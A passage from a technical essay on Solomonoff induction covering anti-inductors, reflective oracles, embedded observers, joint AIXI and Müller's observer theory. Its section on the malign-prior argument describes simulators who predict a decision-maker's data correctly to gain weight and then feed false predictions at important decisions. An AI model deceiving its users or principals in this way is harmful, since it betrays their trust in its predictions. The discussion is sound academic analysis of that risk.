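Now suppose that a source really does compare M(x0) with M(x1) after each record x, and adds the bit with the smaller value, or a 0 if they are equal. The following derivation is not Johnston's or Sterkenburg's, but each step is short. M(x0) and M(x1) add up to at most M(x), so the smaller of them is at most half of M(x). The probability at least halves with every bit. If z is the string of the first n bits that the source produces, then

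M(z) ≤ 2^(−n).

A fair coin would give z a probability of exactly 2^(−n), so M finds the sequence no more likely than coin flips do.

This has a striking consequence for anyone who looks for a pattern in the sequence. Imagine a gambler who starts with one pound and bets on each bit at even odds, following an algorithm. There is a computable measure ν such that the gambler's fortune after z is 2^n · ν(z). Since M dominates ν, ν(z) is at most M(z)/w(ν), and so

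fortune after z ≤ 2^n · M(z)/w(ν) ≤ 1/w(ν).

The gambler's fortune never passes a fixed limit, however long the gambler plays. The share of 1s cannot stay at 60 per cent, for instance, because a gambler who bet on 1s could then grow rich without limit. By a standard theorem, a sequence is random in the sense defined by the logician Per Martin-Löf exactly when M gives its first n bits at most a constant times 2^(−n), for every n. The sequence that always does the opposite of what M predicts meets this condition, so it passes every test for randomness that an algorithm can carry out.

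With a halting oracle, the source can calculate both values to any precision and choose a bit whose value is at most slightly above the smaller one. It does not need to compare the values exactly, which could take forever if they were equal. If the permitted excess shrinks fast enough, M(z) is still at most a constant times 2^(−n), and the sequence is still random.

The toy prior has no such protection. It gives a first 1 a probability of only 1/16, so the source opens with a 1. After that, only the copying program remains, so every later comparison is a tie and the source produces 0s forever. The toy prior treats these 0s as coin flips because, unlike a universal machine, it has no program for a 1 followed by endless 0s. The table compares the cases.

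| Predictor | Output of the source that opposes it | What can learn to predict that output |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0101… | the rule "reverse the last bit" |
| Toy prior | 1000… | the rule "always 0" |
| Any other computable predictor | some computable sequence | M, and some other computable predictor |
| M | a random sequence | a predictor with a halting oracle |

### No computable rival does much better

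The gambler's limit also applies to predictors. If a predictor uses a computable measure ν, its log loss on the first n bits is at least n − log(1/w(ν)). A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip has a log loss of exactly n. A predictor with weight 2^(−100) in M can therefore beat coin-flipping by at most 100 bits over the whole infinite sequence. It could gain some of those bits by having the start of the sequence built in.

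M does almost as well as coin-flipping, because the fair coin is one of the hypotheses in its mixture. Over n bits, M's total log loss exceeds the fair coin's loss of n by at most log(1/w), where w is the weight of the fair coin. M gives each actual bit a probability of at most one half, and its total excess loss is bounded, so these probabilities must tend to one half, the fair coin's prediction. On the toy machine the excess loss is 3 bits, all of it from the first bit.

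The result is less reassuring if the predictor has to name a bit instead of stating a probability. A predictor that always names the bit to which M gives the higher probability is wrong every time, apart from ties. Any algorithm that names a bit each time is right about half the time in the long run, because the sequence is random. By this measure every computable predictor does better than M, even one that always names 0. The errors come from always guessing the more likely bit, even when its probability is only 0.5001. A predictor that drew each guess at random, using M's probabilities, would also be right about half the time, provided the source's bits did not depend on the draws.

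This partly answers Johnston's worry. The existence of an anti-inductor does not mean we should have used a different computable method, since none would have done much better by log loss. But Johnston tentatively assumed that we can eventually predict the more powerful observer perfectly, and we can never do that if the observer is an anti-inductor.

The answer also applies only to M, which nobody can run. Carlsmith points out that if we can run approximations of Solomonoff induction, others can presumably run approximations of its opponent. Suppose that a predictor tries every program of up to 100 bits for a trillion steps each. A source can repeat the same calculation and reverse the result. Its output is computable and has a description barely longer than the predictor's own. M would learn the pattern, as would a predictor built to account for the reversal and given somewhat more computing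 time, but the original predictor never does. An approximation can therefore fail on a sequence with a pattern that some algorithm could find, while M fails only on sequences without one.

### A reasoner that its world cannot contain

Carlsmith draws a more general objection from the anti-inductor. The convergence theorem requires the world to be computable. If the world can contain uncomputable processes, it might contain one that copies the predictor's reasoning and feeds the predictor the opposite of every prediction. The guarantees therefore seem to hold only if nothing in the world can do what the predictor does, so a perfect Solomonoff predictor would have to be outside the world it predicts.

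Wei Dai makes a similar point with a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can describe in a hundred words". For any probability distribution over the whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which it gives less than some extremely small probability. That description of the number is short, so Dai thinks that a correct formalisation of Occam's razor should not make the number so improbable. One can object that the description does not enable an algorithm to find the number. Dai asks how we can rule out uncomputable physics that would let somebody build a device to find it and show it to us.

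The source that opposes M produces a stream of observations by always choosing the next bit to which M gives the smaller value. The phrase "the first million bits of the sequence that always takes the smaller value of M" describes its first million bits in one line, but M gives them a probability of at most 2^(−1,000,000).

M can still predict some bits in some uncomputable worlds. Suppose a box correctly reports whether programs stop, and every program that stops prints at least one bit. The record lists each program, followed by the box's answer and, if the answer is yes, the first bit that the program printed. The rule "after a yes, run the program and predict its first bit" is never wrong, and it always finishes because the box is always right. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues about selected bits therefore applies, so the normalised prior learns to predict these first bits by relying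 on the box's answers, although no algorithm could replace the box. The prior still has no general way to predict the answers themselves.

### Replies from physics and from partial confidence

One reply is that the world contains no uncomputable processes. Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to the Church–Turing thesis to argue that the computable measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". But that thesis concerns procedures a person could follow. It does not imply the claim about nature, which is known as the physical Church–Turing thesis. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the same limits of computability as statisticians.

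If the physical thesis is true, no source could always do the opposite of what M predicts, but this would not protect any predictor that could exist. Every predictor would be computable, so none could use M, and Putnam's argument shows that for each computable predictor, some computable source defeats it.

Another reply, suggested by Carlsmith, is to use Solomonoff induction only for one's confidence in computable worlds. This leaves open what to do with the rest. Suppose somebody puts 90 per cent on computable worlds, uses M for those, and models all other worlds as a fair coin. If the record comes from the source that opposes M, the probabilities that M and the coin give to it stay within a constant factor of each other, however long the record grows. The person's confidence in the two therefore shifts by only a limited amount, and neither M nor the coin ever predicts the record.

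To do better, the person would need a definite hypothesis about the uncomputable process, such as that the source always produces whichever next observation has the smaller value of M. If the person gave this hypothesis any positive weight, they would soon predict the source perfectly. But that would make them a new predictor, and some other source always does the opposite of what the new predictor predicts. Reserving some confidence for uncomputable worlds can therefore protect against any particular source of this kind, but not against all of them.

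### Optimal instead of reliable

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction differently. He argued that we cannot show that induction will succeed, but we may be able to show that it succeeds if any method does. To apply this argument to M, we give up the claim that the world is computable and compare M only with other methods of prediction. The regret bound supports this comparison because it holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. The source that always does the opposite of what M predicts is not a counterexample, because every computable method also fails on it.

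This seems the best of the three replies, because we have much better reason to think our methods are computable than to think nature is. Sterkenburg also sees promise in it but concludes that it fails. One limitation is that the regret bound is weaker than Reichenbach's slogan. It does not guarantee that M's predictions converge on a sequence whenever some rival's do, and Sterkenburg notes that mixtures in general cannot guarantee this.

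The more serious problem is deciding which prediction methods count as available. If only computable predictors count, M is optimal relative to them but is not itself computable, so we have not found an optimal method that anyone could use. We could widen the class to every predictor that corresponds to a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which would include M. Sterkenburg objects that a prediction method consists of its predictions, not the semimeasure behind them, and M's predictions are only limit-computable. If we accept M anyway, we should also accept every other limit-computable predictor. But no predictor in that larger class is optimal, because for each one there is a limit-computable sequence on which it never converges to correct predictions. The same problem arises at every higher level of computability.

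The regret bound still holds despite the objection. M remains a standard for comparing computable methods, and none of them can beat it by more than a constant. But the objection defeats the claim that M is the best method available to us. Replacing M with a computable approximation does not restore that claim, because the approximation loses M's convergence, which is half of the dilemma that Neth describes.

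### Predictors that model one another

An anti-inductor is also a predictor, because it has to work out what its opponent will predict. Matching pennies is a game between two such predictors. Each player chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If both could predict perfectly, the first would copy the second's choice while the second reversed the first's, which is impossible. If each tries to run the other's program, neither finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about programs that have no oracle, and the opponent now has an oracle too.

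Fallenstein and colleagues resolve this with a different imaginary device, a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that program T outputs a 1 greater than p?", and T may itself consult the same oracle. For a program that always finishes, the conditions are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
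- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is greater than one half, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs a 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make 1 − q zero. If it were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make 1 − q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be one half. The program's output is then equivalent to a fair coin flip, and the oracle's random answers are correct.

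Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that satisfies these conditions for all programs at once. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some set of answers is consistent with the behaviour those answers produce. Players who use such an oracle to choose their best action always reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time.

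*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that there is a limit-computable reflective oracle. Its algorithm builds finite tables of approximate answers, discards any table that contradicts itself, and extends the others. It follows that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate, rather than query, the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself. The program could then do the opposite with certainty, so no answer the oracle gave would be correct.

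Reflective oracles also offer a new kind of universal prior. When a program may fail to output anything, the oracle in effect divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so every program yields a true measure. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that the resulting class of strategies has a member that dominates all the others. Anything with access to the oracle can calculate that member's predictions to any precision. So, relative to the oracle, one predictor meets both conditions that Putnam showed to be incompatible.

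Sterkenburg's result about higher levels does not rule this out, because halting oracles and their stronger relatives always give the same answer to the same question, and a reflective oracle need not. Suppose a source asks the oracle whether the dominant predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half, and then does the opposite. The source belongs to the class, so the predictor's probabilities converge to the source's with probability one. But if the predictor gave a 1 even slightly more than one half, the source would be certain to produce a 0, and the two probabilities would be far apart. The predictor must therefore give exactly one half from some point on. That is the only value at which the oracle may answer at random, so the source ends up producing random bits.

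Game theorists had wanted such a class since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who give some probability to one another's actual strategies learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium. It was hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Wyeth and colleagues state that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and supply a solution. Their class contains every computable strategy, and with a suitable choice of oracle everything in it is limit-computable. They also prove that players who don't know the rules of the game can approach equilibrium if they keep exploring by occasionally drawing a hypothesis at random and acting on it for a while. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, and a variant called the reflective universal inductor,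 for agents that also predict their own actions.

A 2001 argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs in matching pennies, the two choices are almost never exactly equal in value to a player. Rational players then don't randomise, and they fail to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can adjust a player's beliefs until the two choices are exactly equal in value, which their solution requires.

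The reflective-oracle approach also depends on everyone using the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can differ wherever the conditions that define them allow more than one answer. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Without consulting the shared oracle, a source with a halting oracle could still calculate the probabilities that a limit-computable reflective oracle gives to a predictor, and then choose the less likely bit. Johnston's more powerful observer would be no worse than a coin only if it could distinguish more than we do but compute nothing that our shared oracle could not.

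## An observer who is part of the world being predicted

An anti-inductor has to be in the same world as the predictor it opposes. Ordinary observers are also part of the world they observe, and their eyes, nerves and notebooks obey the same laws as everything else in it. But the universal prior M is defined using only a machine, its input and the bits it prints. The observer's world enters the calculation only if a program simulates it to print the observer's bits.

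### The world and the read-out rule

A program that works by simulating a world needs two parts. One gives the laws and the starting state, from which the machine calculates everything that happens in that world. The other is a read-out rule, which finds the observer in the simulated world and translates the observer's states into bits on the output tape.

The read-out rule can be long. Fixed-length addresses for 10^50 places and times need about 166 bits each. Reading a file on a hard drive is harder still, because the rule must follow the drive as it moves through space and specify which patterns of magnetisation count as a 1. For a person, the rule must also specify which events count as observations, which remained unsettled in the thermometer example.

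Suppose two programs print the same observer's bits. One simulates a world with simple laws, where the observer is hard to find among a vast number of similar inhabitants. The other simulates a world with complicated laws and only one inhabitant.

| | Simple laws | Complicated laws |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 300 bits | 900 bits |
| Read-out rule | 700 bits | 80 bits |
| Whole program | 1,000 bits | 980 bits |
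| Weight in M | 2^(−1000) | 2^(−980) |

The second program has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the first. If only the laws counted, the first would have 2^600 times the weight of the second. So a preference for short programs is not the same as a preference for simple laws. Müller likewise notes that a probable world must be simple to describe together with "your place in it".

Read-out rules also matter within a single world. Suppose two people have had identical experiences until today, and tomorrow one will see a red lamp and the other a green one. If the rule that finds the first person is 80 bits long and the rule that finds the second is 90, these two programs give red 1,024 times as much weight as green, although one person sees each colour.

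Carlsmith suggests that a program might be shorter if the same bits both described the laws and served as the observer's address. M would still be well defined, because it sums over all programs whatever their structure. But we could no longer work out which observer M gives more weight to by comparing the lengths of read-out rules alone.

### Right predictions from the wrong world

If the two programs in the table print the same bits forever, no observation can change the ratio of their weights. If the world with simple laws is the real one, M may predict every bit correctly while giving a million times more weight to a false account of where the bits come from. This doesn't conflict with the convergence theorem, which concerns only the probability of the next bit.

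Carlsmith's example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A short rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns on the grid can carry out any computation, so a large enough grid could simulate our physics, if our physics is computable. A program might run the Game of Life until such a simulation appeared, then print what one of the simulated people observes. The weight M gives a program doesn't depend on its running time, so this program could have more weight than one that simulates our physics directly, even if it ran for billions of years before printing anything.

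If the simulation is exact, no observation can distinguish it from unsimulated physics. Someone who inspected the machine's work tape to learn what the world is made of would conclude that it is made of live and dead cells. If nothing is simulating our physics, that conclusion is false, but it never causes a wrong prediction.

Every method of learning from observation has trouble choosing between theories that predict the same observations. M prefers the shorter program, but which program is shorter depends on the machine. Suppose a second universal machine has a code for the simple laws that is 50 bits shorter, and the other lengths stay the same. On that machine the simple world has 2^30 times the weight of the complicated one. Two observers who use these machines will come to agree about the next bit if the bits come from a computable measure. But the odds they give to the two worlds will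 always differ by a factor of 2^50, because both worlds' programs predict the same observations.

### Simulators with a motive

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that the inhabitants of simple worlds might run simulations to influence what M predicts. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail, with six main premises.

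1. Some very short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent life appears. Xu guesses that the Game of Life, a suitable starting pattern and a simple read-out rule would together take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though the range could be anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes.
2. The inhabitants gain control over much of their world and discover that its laws are simple. They infer that programs that simulate their world have a large weight in M.
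3. They work out which read-out rules are short and take control of the events that those rules read. In the Game of Life, a short rule might sample one cell near the original live cells at regular intervals.
4. Somebody in another world uses M to make an important decision, which the inhabitants want to influence.
5. The inhabitants simulate that other world and copy the decision-maker's data onto the channels they control. A program that simulates the inhabitants' world then predicts the data correctly until they choose to send something false.
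6. Such programs have at least as much weight as the honest ones, which simulate the decision-maker's world and read the actual sensor.

The sixth premise is the hardest to assess. Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits, as in the table, and the simulators' world and a simple read-out rule together take 128 bits. If it takes k more bits to single out our record from everything else the simulators might send, their program has 128 + k bits, so it outweighs the honest one if k is less than 872.

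Christiano and Xu expect k to be small because the simulators can work out which data are worth copying. The simulators can ignore anyone whose universal machine gives the simulators' world little weight. Xu guesses that this leaves between one world in a million and one in a billion, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these cases would reduce k by 30 to 40 bits. Xu also estimates that identifying such a decision takes at least a million bytes of data, which would let even a complicated program compete with the honest one. But a short program can print a long record, so we can't tell from the amount of raw data how long the honest program has to be.

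Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the lie into it. The program contains only the laws of the simulators' world, and the simulators decide to lie for their own reasons.

Dominance limits how many prediction errors the simulators could cause. If a 1,000-bit program prints the whole record, M's total log loss on the record is at most 1,000 bits. Each prediction that gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to this loss, so there can be at most 1,000 such predictions. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and the simulators would save the errors for decisions they cared about. The argument is therefore consistent with the convergence theorem.

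### Whether the simulators could succeed

Michael Cohen objects in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the simulators cannot find out what the machine prints. The output tape is write-only, so nothing on it affects their world. Cohen imagines a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", which gives 3^80 (about 10^38) possibilities. Even simulators who knew every law of their world would have no evidence about which one was true, however intelligent they were. Cohen concludes that sensible beings would not use resources on guessing.

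Christiano answers in the comments that honest programs face a similar difficulty. None of those 10^38 sets of instructions reads a camera's recording, because instructions for finding a camera must be much longer. Among the longer rules, Christiano expects far more to read something conspicuous, such as the highest-energy events in the world's history, than to read one particular camera. The simulators could control many conspicuous events at once. They could also make the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent, which would reduce their programs' weight by about 7 bits. Christiano grants that a camera on the early Earth has an advantage because it exists earlier, when less is going on in the world, but thinks this advantage is tiny.

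Cohen is right that the simulators cannot guess better than the true distribution of read-out rules allows. But Christiano's argument requires only that the rules they can control have more total weight than the rules that find our camera, and Cohen's limit doesn't rule that out. Whether the simulators would try is a separate question, and we have little evidence about their motives.

A later objection, raised by the blogger nostalgebraist in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), is that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the computing power needed to understand it well enough to control it. One reply is that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. The simulators might therefore predict the results of a calculation without repeating all of it.

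With M itself, the gap would have to be infinite, because nobody in a computable world can calculate M. A decision-maker in such a world therefore has to use an approximation, which might stop a program long before any simulators had evolved. For this reason, Xu considers a prior that penalises long running times, but warns that a world with very fast simulators might still dominate.

Xu also suggests using very detailed historical facts to choose the universal machine, so that simulators could not easily predict which prior the decision-maker would use. The arbitrary choice of machine would then help protect the decision-maker. The simulator argument also cannot hold equally for every universal machine, because some machines have a one-digit code for the honest program and others have a one-digit code for the simulators' world.

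Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives the argument some credence but has many reservations. Wyeth's reason is that M does not favour worlds that contain something computing the prediction, although anything that reasons about our universe is part of that universe. A reply to the post predicts that the argument will fail when someone tries to formalise it, and adds that it may or may not apply to the approximations a real robot would use.

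The argument is unproven, since its sixth premise compares program lengths that nobody knows. Even if it is sound, M(x) is still a definite number for every string x, and the argument would show only that this number depends partly on what the inhabitants of other simulated worlds want.

### Putting the observer inside

Wyeth's point is one form of a broader complaint that the formalism places the observer outside the world, reading a fixed channel. Critics call this picture Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the material world. A reviewer of Xu's essay blames this picture for the simulator problem. In the reviewer's story, a being summoned to save a kingdom asks why it is itself and not a milkmaid. The laws of the kingdom don't explain this, but the hypothesis that simulators chose to simulate that being does. Such a hypothesis needs a shorter bridge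 rule (another name for a read-out rule). The reviewer expects the same problem for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations of its own observations, whether or not it uses M.

One remedy would be to give each world a weight based only on its laws, then divide that weight among the read-out rules. In the table's example, ignoring the length of the read-out rule would give the simple world its advantage of 2^600. But then every world would account for every record, because some rules print a string they already contain, whatever happens in the world. There are also infinitely many rules, so they cannot all have the same positive weight.

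We would therefore have to allow only rules that read an actual observer, which requires defining an observer in terms of the simulated physics. If a world had finitely many observers, we could then divide its weight equally among them. The two people with 80-bit and 90-bit addresses would count equally, and the odds on a red lamp would be even. But the definition of M contains nothing that could identify an observer in this way.

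Wyeth and Hutter instead change what the prior predicts. AIXI, the standard agent that chooses actions with a universal prior, takes its own actions as given and assigns probabilities only to the observations that follow. They study a variant, joint AIXI, that also predicts its own actions, so the same laws can explain both actions and observations. Suppose a robot running joint AIXI notices that every other robot of its model stops at noon. It could come to expect that it will stop too, whereas ordinary AIXI would assign no probability to its own stopping.

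With this change, the main convergence theorem does not apply because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its prior. Wyeth and Hutter have to rely on the theorems about selected bits instead.

The same mismatch arises when the world contains a second agent like the first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that if an AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among the hypotheses the first one considers. Reflective oracles fix this by allowing the hypotheses to include the predictor itself.

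A more direct answer to Wyeth's complaint would be to keep only those programs whose simulated world contains the predictor. No program would qualify if the predictor used M, because a computable world cannot contain anything that calculates M. Some programs would qualify if it used a computable approximation, but no algorithm could reliably identify them, because asking whether a simulated world will ever contain a particular predictor is like asking whether a program will ever stop.

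Separate weights change the odds between worlds, while joint AIXI and reflective oracles let the predictor's hypotheses cover its own behaviour. But all of these approaches start with a record produced by particular events in the world, so someone still has to specify those events.

### Müller's observers have no place in a world

Müller avoids the problem by leaving the world out of the postulates, and calls observers unembedded. In this theory, if many brains and computers contain the same state, there is no further fact about which of them is the observer, so the theory needs no rule for finding the observer.

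Müller applies this to a simulated being called Charlie. A computer on your desk simulates a simple world, and you have been watching Charlie live in it. The third-person probabilities describe what the simulation will do to the data that represent Charlie. The first-person probabilities come from the universal prior and describe what Charlie will experience next. If Charlie's state contains enough information about the simulated world, the prior predicts that this world will continue, and the two sets of probabilities nearly agree.

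You then put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The third-person probabilities change at once, because the simulated Charlie is about to see a rabbit. The first-person probabilities do not change, because they depend only on Charlie's present state, which you have not altered. Suppose it takes 400 bits to describe the undisturbed world and Charlie's place in it, and another 60 to describe the rabbit and when it arrives. If the programs for the world with and without the rabbit dominate the prior, the first-person probability that Charlie will see the rabbit is 2^(−60), or about one in 10^18.

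Charlie will therefore almost certainly continue to experience a world without the rabbit, whatever happens on your screen. Müller calls the figure on the screen a probabilistic changeling, after the folklore about a being left in place of a human child. It may be just as conscious as Charlie was, but its experiences are no longer what Charlie should expect. For the same reason, Müller holds that switching off a simulation does not end its inhabitants' experiences if nothing outside the simulation has interfered with it.

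This also gives Müller an answer to the argument that we probably live in a simulation, which assumes that if simulated people greatly outnumber others, you are probably one of them. In Müller's theory, the numbers make no difference. Müller asks instead whether your next state will reveal a simulation, as it would if a strange face replaced the Moon, and thinks induction makes this unlikely. If a simulation runs without interference, being inside it is no different from being in the same world unsimulated. With the Game of Life, observation could not settle which of these was true, but Müller denies that there is any fact about which is true.

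The theory still involves read-out rules. To apply it to Charlie, someone has to translate the computer's memory into a bit string. Müller allows any computable method, but the encoding theorem does not cover every pair of such methods. The prior also still sums over programs that contain read-out rules. The 400 bits in the example include a description of Charlie's place in the simulated world, so a longer description would lower the chance of that world continuing for Charlie.

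In Solomonoff induction, simulators who controlled enough of the prior could make an observer expect something false. In Müller's theory, the prior determines what happens next, so the observer would actually experience whatever the simulators sent. Müller's assurance that the Moon will probably stay where it is therefore requires the simulators' programs to have little weight. As with the disintegrating Boltzmann brain, that weight cannot be small for every universal machine.
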